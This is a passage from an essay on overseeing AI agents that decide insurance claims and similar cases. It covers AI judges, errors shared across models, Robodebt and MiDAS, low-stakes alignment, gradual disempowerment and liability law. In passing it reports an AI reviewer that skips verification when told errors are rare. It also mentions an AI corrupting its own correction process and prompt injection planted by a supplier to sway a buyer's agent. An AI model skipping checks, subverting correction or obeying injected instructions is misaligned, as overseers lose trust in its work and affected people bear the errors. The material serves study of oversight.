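An organisation can also have a second AI model check the agent, an arrangement called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge receives the claim file, the policy, the agent's decision and instructions on what counts as an error, and returns a verdict, often with a score and a reason. It should have the original documents, because a model that only summarises what other agents decided may never receive the evidence against those decisions. Allianz describes the audit agent in Project Nemo this way. An insurer can also hide the agent's decision, have the second model decide the claim afresh, and compare the two decisions.

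AI judges can agree closely with experts. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), an AI judge's verdicts on whether diagnoses were correct matched clinicians' with an F1 score of about 0.87 to 0.88. F1 is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It is much more informative than a simple percentage of agreement, which can be high even when the judge catches no mistakes. If 2% of claims are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time.

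Counting how many known errors a checker finds is more useful. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on published AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83.2% of the problems it flagged in unaltered papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tried 11 AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Newer models have already replaced GPT-5.5 and probably find more errors.

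All 11 systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI-drafted legal documents, argues that nobody can find an omission by reviewing the output, because nothing in it points to what is absent, so the only way to find one is to redo the work. That is slightly overstated, since a reader who knows what a document should contain can notice a gap. A checklist gives a model some of that knowledge, which is how the Los Angeles assistant finds missing evidence, but somebody has to put the right item on the list. A checker reviewing the tax advice about Anna's condo would need to know that her exemption could expire.

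An AI checker may also skip checks when it judges that they aren't worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed figures drafted by another AI and could look up the true value of each line. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saved time overall once the error rate passed 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but almost every review checked either every line or none, and the switch came near 4.5%. This behaviour is sensible, but it means that an insurer that tells a checker its agent is 98% accurate may get very little checking. In all 20 cases where a lookup exposed a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it.

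Judges also tend to favour models like themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was often larger for models from the same company. The judge understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. An insurer that saves money by checking a new agent with an older, weaker model could therefore investigate decisions the agent got right.

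### Shared mistakes

Suppose an insurer's agent makes 40,000 errors in two million claims and a checker catches 90% of them, leaving 4,000. If the insurer adds a second checker that would also catch 90% of the 40,000 on its own, the number of errors left depends on how many of those 4,000 the second checker also misses.

| Chance that the added checker misses an error the original checker missed | Errors left |
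|---|---|
| 10% (their misses are independent) | 400 |
| 30% | 1,200 |
| 60% | 2,400 |
| 100% (they miss the same errors) | 4,000 |

AI models share many of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, which weakens the case for expecting better models to be better checks on each other. Some of the shared errors may occur because a question has a tempting wrong answer, but some real decisions, such as those on insurance claims, also have one.

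These percentages can't be used directly in the table because they describe which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong. Litvak's test comes closer to measuring that. If the 11 systems' misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed about 1 error in 6,500. They all missed 7 in 100. Several of the systems were versions of the same model, which explains part of the difference, and some errors were harder than others for all the systems.

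Still, the different models together found 93 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors. An insurer that wants a second opinion would therefore do better to use a different company's model.

A checker that catches 90% of errors can also miss every error of one kind. It might find every arithmetic mistake but misread "wear and tear" in the same way as the agent. All 4,000 remaining errors could then affect customers with the same kind of damage.

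### Reading every decision

Despite these faults, an AI checker can read every claim, which no affordable human team can do. Suppose the checker that catches 90% of errors also wrongly flags 2% of sound decisions. Out of two million claims, it would flag 75,200, of which 36,000 would be real errors. Running the checker on every claim would cost $80,000, at four cents each. Having people review the flagged claims would cost about $250,000, or the work of fewer than four full-time staff, while having them read every file would cost $6.7 million. If the same staff read 75,200 claims chosen at random, only about 1,500 of those would contain errors.

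A checker that caught only 60% of 40,000 errors, like the one in *To Err Is Human*, would still flag 24,000 for human reviewers. This is the best practical argument that organisations can check agents' work more thoroughly than they ever checked their staff's.

The arrangement also reduces the rarity effect, since nearly half of the flagged claims are real errors. Reviewers may also benefit from an AI's warnings. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial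 can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

People still have to act correctly on what an AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI review of US food assistance cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI review alone, and 25 reached it when staff also gave the unflagged cases an ordinary review. Results under the combined approach worsened more when staff failed to correct a flagged error than when the AI missed one, because flagged cases got no further review.

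The insurer also has to check how well the checker works. Another model could do this, but the insurer would then need to know how good that model was, so eventually people have to decide some claims carefully without relying on either system. The insurer can plant known errors, including omissions, among the claims the checker reads, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model. It can also have people investigate a random sample of the claims the checker passed.

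That sample gets harder to review as the checker improves. In the example above, the checker passes about 1.92 million claims, of which 4,000, or roughly one in 480, are wrong. Someone who investigates 3,000 of them will come across about six errors. People who miss half of what they are looking for when it appears one time in ten are unlikely to do better when it appears one time in 480, so the insurer would have to plant errors in the claims they review too.

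## When do many small decisions add up to serious harm?

Suppose the 4,000 errors that the checker misses are all refusals of $180 claims. Customers would lose $720,000 in total, but hardly anyone would lose more than $180, and the insurer could repay them all if it knew who they were. Each decision is low-stakes, but the stakes of the whole class depend on how many decisions share a fault and how long the fault lasts.

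### The same average, a different risk

If the agent gets 1% of its 2,000,000 yearly claims wrong, it makes 20,000 wrong decisions in an average year. A bad year could be barely worse than that if the errors have separate causes, but a hundred times worse if they share one.

| How errors arise | Average per year | Standard deviation | What the years look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim has its own 1% chance of error | 20,000 | 141 | Nearly always between 19,700 and 20,300 errors |
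| There are 100 equally common kinds of claim, and each kind has its own 1% chance of a fault that spoils all its claims | 20,000 | 19,900 | No errors in 37% of years, 20,000 in another 37%, and more in the rest |
| There is a 1% chance of one fault that spoils every claim | 20,000 | 199,000 | No errors in 99 years out of 100, and 2,000,000 in the other |

The standard deviation measures how far a year's total typically lies from the average. For *n* claims with unrelated errors and an error rate of *p*, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With 2,000,000 claims and a 1% error rate, that is √(2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 141. When one fault spoils either every claim or none, the standard deviation is *n*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 199,000.

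If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can set aside $3.6 million a year to correct them, and the actual cost will rarely differ from that by more than about $50,000. If they come from one shared fault, it needs nothing in most years and $360 million in the year the fault occurs. It would also have a 90% chance of running the agent for ten years without seeing the fault, and its auditors would correctly find no errors in that time.

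If a fault made the agent refuse every claim, customers would expose it within days. A fault that affects only one kind of claim is likely to last longer. For example, if the agent misreads the rule for damaged pushchairs, it may get 20,000 claims wrong while 99% of the caseload looks normal.

### One model, many organisations

A fault can also spread beyond one organisation when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, or with algorithms built from the same parts. This is called algorithmic monoculture. Suppose the air-conditioning firm that lost its $9,000 contract looks for work at five other companies, and each company's agent has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the firm is 1 in 100,000. If all five companies use the same agent and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10.

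Bommasani and colleagues call this pattern outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They found that algorithms trained on the same data reliably concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. When developers adapted one large general-purpose model for different uses, the result depended on how they adapted it. Those models are old, but Kim and colleagues found that newer models also make many of the same mistakes as one another.

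Sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when the algorithm is good. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm does better by using a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own. But the two people they hire can be worse on average than if each firm had used its own algorithm, because the second firm adds no new information when it takes the next name on the same list.

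Some critics object to monoculture on grounds of fairness. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises an argument by Creel and Hellman that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. It also reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same service to screen résumés.

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that the danger is smaller than critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. The five companies still need someone to service their air conditioning, so if they all reject one firm, other firms get the work. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination than many that interact.

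The first reply is much weaker for claims and benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can exclude more people when everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Insurance claims work in a similar way, because an insurer pays every claim that meets the policy and has no quota to fill. A traveller also can't take a refused claim to another insurer, so she would face the same misreading of "wear and tear" twice only if whoever heard her appeal relied on the same model.

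### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's income for a year or a period of employment from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, reporting everything correctly. If the software spread her A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, she would appear to have earned A$500 in each fortnight when she had reported earning nothing. The government would then demand money from her unless she could show otherwise, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier.

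Officials had previously compared tax and welfare records only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to investigate. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials deliberately left their phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. When someone did not respond, the software averaged their income.

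According to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (roughly A$4,100 each) and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures don't give an error rate, because some of these people did owe money. When officials recalculated the debts properly, some were at least as large as the amount already recovered.

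In late 2014 the government's own lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the law, which bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

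A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions also repeatedly rejected averaging. One of its members was the legal scholar Terry Carney. The department could have appealed against his 2017 rulings, which would have made the cases public, but it did not appeal and kept averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

In 2021 the government settled a class action over robodebt for A$112 million. After the Royal Commission published new evidence, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved that settlement in June 2026. Of the new money, A$475 million is compensation and up to A$60 million is for distributing it. People who made repayments can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the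 scheme began (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake between October 2013 and August 2015, when the state's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Michigan charged penalties of four times the disputed sum, which left many people facing demands for tens of thousands of dollars, according to Government Technology. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt.

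Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, but that review covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. A fuller review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also went to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

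Even the cases that investigators handled had a good chance of being wrong. Those cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't show how much the investigators helped. In a partial review of those cases, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages, the same shortcut Australia used, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

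In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid without intending to be. A computer can find an overpayment by comparing two numbers, but Michigan automated fraud findings in the same way, even though fraud also requires intent, which takes judgment to establish.

Government Technology reports that officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings. The state refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. A class action settlement provided a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, and the court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's latest settlement, for $55 million, covers more than 23,000 workers but concerns benefits claimed during the pandemic, not MiDAS, according to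 the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

Both systems followed fixed rules that officials could have inspected, and neither was an AI agent. Robodebt's central rule fits in a sentence. Such rules are easy to read, as people who argue that machine decisions are easier to audit point out, but that didn't help when officials weren't looking or had reasons not to. Replaying a Robodebt decision wouldn't have helped either, because the software would have averaged the same income in the same way and produced the same debt. Somebody had to decide the case again using payslips. With MiDAS, an official who carefully redid just three random fraud findings that the system had made alone would have had a better than 99% chance of finding a wrong one.

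### Why small losses go unchallenged

About 7% of MiDAS's fraud findings went to appeal. For Robodebt, SBS News' *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports that the tribunal had decided just over 400 cases and set aside the debt in a third of them. The department replied that the debts set aside were under 0.1% of its completed reviews that had found a debt, so fewer than 0.3% of the debts had reached a decision on appeal. The small number of successful appeals mainly showed how few people had appealed, though the department treated it as a sign that the scheme was working.

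Michigan is unusual because the state eventually checked the findings that nobody had contested. A lack of objection turned out to be very poor evidence that a decision was correct.

It is sensible not to appeal a refused claim if the sum is small enough. A traveller with an 80% chance of recovering $180 can expect to gain $144 by appealing, but if the appeal takes her four hours and she values her time at $40 an hour, it costs her $160. Every wrongly refused customer might give up for the same reason, and the insurer would then keep millions of dollars without receiving a complaint.

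People with more to lose may not be able to afford a challenge. Michigan Public (2015) describes a man who used $2,000 he had saved for his taxes to hire a lawyer and fight a MiDAS fraud finding. He won because there was no evidence against him. Others may not have known in time that they could appeal. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency hadn't given people proper notice. In Australia, welfare appeals to the tribunal are free, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes that people may still lack the resources or knowledge to bring one.

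An organisation can partly make up for this by tracing the cause of each successful appeal, as it would for an error found in a sample. The Royal Commission found that the departments behind Robodebt had no system for learning from tribunal decisions. The Ombudsman now recommends that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on how often the tribunal overturns their agency's decisions and why.

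That advice may be hard to enforce. In October 2024 Australia's Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts that also depended on how it divided up people's income. It said it would apply its own reading of the law instead of a recent tribunal decision.

### Losing the people who can judge a case

To correct a large number of decisions, an organisation needs people who can make them properly. At ten minutes a claim, the insurer would need about 200 clerks to decide its two million claims. If an agent decided 99% of them, two clerks could handle the rest. But if the insurer then discovered a fault and had to reopen a year's claims, it would have only two clerks who knew how to decide them.

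The Robodebt scheme generated so many inquiries that the department hired short-term staff who lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Michigan finished reviewing its fraud findings in August 2017, two years after it stopped making them automatically.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that skills may decline even before AI takes over a task, which it calls "anticipatory disinvestment". If a company expects to automate claims next year, it has little reason to train adjusters now, and young people have little reason to take up the work. With fewer skilled adjusters, automation then looks more necessary. This argument is plausible, but the paper has no measurements to support it.

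The loss of skill would also weaken audits. A new reviewer who learns what "wear and tear" means by reading the agent's past decisions will learn the agent's mistakes too. When she later decides a claim afresh, she may agree with the agent because she learned from its decisions. The insurer could guard against this by having people decide a random 1% of claims without seeing the agent's answers, then comparing the two sets of decisions. Reviewing these 20,000 claims at ten minutes each would cost about $133,000 a year, and the insurer would keep two more experienced clerks.

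### Christiano's condition

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little and we care only about average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system will still make mistakes when it meets something new, but under these conditions its operators will correct it before the mistakes add up to much harm.

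Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, and let *k* be the delay before correction, counted in decisions. After *T* decisions, Christiano wants the total loss, compared with a system that had behaved as intended throughout, to be no more than roughly proportional to

*ρk*√*T*

Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions. But the bound is useful only if *ρk*, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake.

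For the insurer, *ρ* is about $180. If it finds and corrects faults within a week, *k* is about 38,000 claims and *ρk* is $6.9 million, or about 2% of the $360 million in claims it decides each year. If it takes a year, *ρk* is the whole $360 million. These are worst cases in which every claim goes wrong, but they show that whether a $180 decision is low-stakes can depend on how quickly an insurer corrects its agent.

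Robodebt failed the condition because the delay was too long. One debt of A$4,100 meant little to the government, but it made hundreds of thousands of such demands before it stopped. A single demand could also harm the person who received it far more than the sum suggests. The Federal Court refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. In Michigan, a refund couldn't give people back the homes they had lost. An organisation that sets *ρ* by looking only at its own costs will therefore set it too low.

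Christiano wrote about a simplified research problem, and two of his assumptions are hard to meet in an office. He starts by assuming that operators can tell how good each decision was, although he acknowledges that in reality they can't. An insurer that relies on complaints knows much less about its decisions. He also assumes that the AI can't quickly corrupt the process that corrects it. In Robodebt, an official rather than an AI misled the Ombudsman, which had much the same effect.

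### Small decisions and human influence

Small decisions can also cause harm when none of them is an error. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets one AI system coordinate its repairs, electricity prices and police patrols. The system sends more patrols to places with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents there, and investment shifts to neighbourhoods that already do well. An auditor who checked each decision against the system's objectives would pass all of them.

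Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to society as a whole. They argue that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers and taxpayers. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. Competition pushes each organisation to delegate more, and companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way without a sudden takeover, and that the loss could become irreversible and even end in human extinction.

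In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that this account treats technology as the driving force and leaves out the ways people resist. The account's feedback loops all make matters worse. He expects conflict and organised opposition to change the course of events, as they often have with earlier technologies.

Robodebt did provoke that kind of opposition. People who had received demands went to the tribunal, lawyers brought a class action, and a new government set up a Royal Commission. This supports Jedlička, though the scheme still lasted more than four years. Having people run the scheme was not a safeguard either. The Royal Commission described the lengths to which public servants went to please ministers. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore overrate how well institutions that depend on human workers protect the public.

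Their narrower point about skill is more convincing, and doesn't depend on their predictions about humanity's future. Robodebt's calculation was simple and some people still had their payslips, so its opponents could show that the debts were wrong. It would be much harder to challenge 400,000 judgments about wear and tear if everyone who had learned to make them had left.

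## Who is answerable for a decision that no person made?

People who dispute an agent's decision usually know whom to sue. If an insurer's agent wrongly refuses the traveller's $180 claim, the insurer has broken its contract with her. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or explain how the agent went wrong. But answering for a decision can mean being liable for it, being able to justify it, or being willing to put it right, and an organisation may do one of these without the others.

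### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto. When he applied for the reduction, the airline refused it.

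The dispute led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

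Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling doesn't bind higher courts, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes the tribunal's analysis as rather superficial. The tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence against a claim of carelessness.

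Establishing liability was still easier than getting the error explained and corrected. Air Canada never explained why its chatbot gave that answer. One of its employees had admitted the "misleading words" a year before the ruling, yet the airline kept contesting the refund. The order also covered only Moffatt, so Air Canada didn't have to look for other passengers who had received the same advice.

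### Contracts that nobody read

Software can make a binding contract without anyone reading it. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The version in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. A company therefore can't escape a bad contract just because its AI purchasing agent negotiated it alone.

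The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes whatever an automated system does to the person or company using it, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) confirms in its guide to the law that this covers an insurer's automated refusal of a claim.

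Even after an action has been attributed to a party, a court may still have to decide what that party intended. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. A buyer who had told an agent only to "get a good deal" might use this argument to challenge an unusual penalty clause. The commission considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and used, but left the matter to judges.

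Singapore's Court of Appeal had already faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its supply of market prices. Trading software belonging to a customer, B2C2, fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software accepted that price on behalf of other customers whose positions it was closing automatically. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether, another cryptocurrency. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

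A party generally can't enforce a contract if it knew the other side was mistaken about a fundamental term. Nobody at B2C2 knew of the trades when they took place. Because the software followed fixed rules, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and intended up to the time of the trades. He hadn't set the price to exploit other people's mistakes, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them.

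The majority's approach is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price it offers. The model law has an optional rule that resembles Mance's approach. Under this rule, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known that.

If a buyer's agent agreed to pay $90,000 for the $9,000 air-conditioning contract, this rule would probably release the buyer. If the agent agreed to $9,090, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the contract would bind the buyer. A company whose agent accepts slightly worse terms than necessary on thousands of contracts probably couldn't set aside any of them.

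A supplier that plants hidden instructions for the buyer's agent is in a weaker position, because it knows the buyer didn't expect the result. It might argue that prompt injection is a familiar risk the buyer should have anticipated. Other law, such as fraud law, could still help the buyer.

### Can a vendor be liable too?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US employment discrimination law also covers an employer's "agent", which here means a person or company acting for the employer, not a piece of software.

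In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. The plaintiffs alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

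One difficulty with this theory is that in common law an agent acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. They can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. The same argument counts against a company that blames its vendor's secret model, since the company could have stopped using the model.

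The case has grown since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over pursue an age discrimination claim together, though the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law, including for applicants outside the state. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

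On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject class treatment and to break up the group of age-discrimination claimants, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday's arguments show how much the plaintiffs depend on records. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age group. Applicants can't easily tell whether they were scored, because a rejection looks the same either way. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Law360 reports that Workday has tested its software for bias, but a judge ruled that it need not hand over the test data because attorney-client privilege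 protects it. Even if the law can hold Workday liable, the plaintiffs may therefore be unable to show what its software did to them.

### Four hundred sign-offs a day

Suppose an insurer asks one employee to sign off 400 of its AI agent's decisions a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. Reviewing each for five minutes, as assumed earlier, would take 33 hours. If 2% of the decisions are wrong and she catches half of those, she will approve about 1,000 wrong decisions a year under her own name, and it is unclear whether she or anyone else could justify them.

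The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. Matthias thought that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do, it is unjust to blame either of them for it, and there may be nobody else to blame.

This describes a single wrong refusal quite well. The developer had never heard of the traveller's suitcase, the manager didn't know how the agent would read the photograph, and the employee had 72 seconds. It fits the 1,000 wrong approvals much less well, because the manager could have predicted roughly how many there would be from a sample and reduced them by hiring more reviewers. Many agents also run on models that stay fixed between updates, so an insurer can test them before use in a way that it could not test Matthias's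 constantly learning machines. The gap is most plausible when an agent fails in a way that careful testing would have missed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. In a 2019 paper, she compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who becomes a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a failure and protects the system's reputation, though they may have had little control over the system. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

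The employee with 400 decisions is an obvious candidate, because an investigator would find her approval in the file and might look no further. She would deserve some blame if she approved a refusal in a file that plainly contains no photograph, or noticed a pattern of errors and kept quiet. But she can't fairly answer for errors that would take five minutes to find. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to establish how many agents one person can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. They also warn of steep "authority gradients", an aviation term for differences in rank or experience that stop people from speaking up. A junior reviewer may know that 400 is too many but be afraid to tell her manager.

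A common reply to both Matthias and Elish is that the organisation chose the process and so must answer for it. The insurer picked the agent, set the quota of 400 and decided what error rate to accept. It can't plead that the agent was unpredictable, because it chose to use an unpredictable agent. This seems right to me about the process, though holding "the organisation" answerable can amount to naming nobody. The insurer should be able to say which manager set the quota and what evidence the manager had.

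Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration or monitoring, from political errors in deciding how to trade one value against another. He is writing about governments, but an insurer makes similar choices. A manager can answer for failing to notice that the agent's accuracy had dropped. If the insurer accepted more wrong refusals to employ fewer reviewers, the executive who approved that trade should defend it.

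Even a well-chosen process doesn't justify every decision that comes out of it. Suppose the insurer shows that its agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims and that its adjusters used to wrongly refuse 4%. That is a good reason to use the agent, but it doesn't explain why the traveller's own claim failed, and hers may be among the 2%. To explain that, somebody has to look at the wheel and the policy and decide the claim again. The insurer can do this for everyone who asks, though not for all two million claims.

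### Dividing the loss by contract

A refused claim may involve three companies: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that built a claims agent on it, and the insurer that uses the agent. The traveller can usually pursue the insurer without involving the other two, and the insurer then has to recover what it can from them. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims against suppliers to other law, so what the insurer recovers depends mostly on the contracts between the companies.

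A warranty is a promise about how the product will perform, while an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, often from claims by outsiders. Vendors tend to limit both, and software contracts commonly cap the vendor's total liability at about a year's fees.

Suppose the insurer pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and the vendor pays the developer $50,000. A fault in the model makes the agent wrongly refuse 20,000 claims of $180 each, which will cost $3.6 million to correct. If each contract caps liability at one year's fees, the insurer can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor, and the vendor at most $50,000 from the developer. The insurer bears about 94% of the loss, although it had the least control over the model.

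The caps aren't unreasonable, because a developer that charges a fraction of a cent for an answer can't insure every use its customers make of it and doesn't know what those uses are. A more sensible contract would assign each kind of error to whoever can best prevent it. The insurer could pay for errors caused by ambiguous policy wording, and the vendor for errors caused by changing the model without notice. But the insurer would have to prove which of these caused the error, so the contract should also entitle it to the vendor's logs and to advance notice of updates.

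A client can sometimes get money back for poor work, as Deloitte's client did, but it is much better placed to ask for protection before it signs. Santoro wants public bodies to award contracts only to vendors that demonstrate their safeguards. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for deals between businesses that use automated systems, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not adopted this draft when they circulated it in May.

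### Can the risk be priced?

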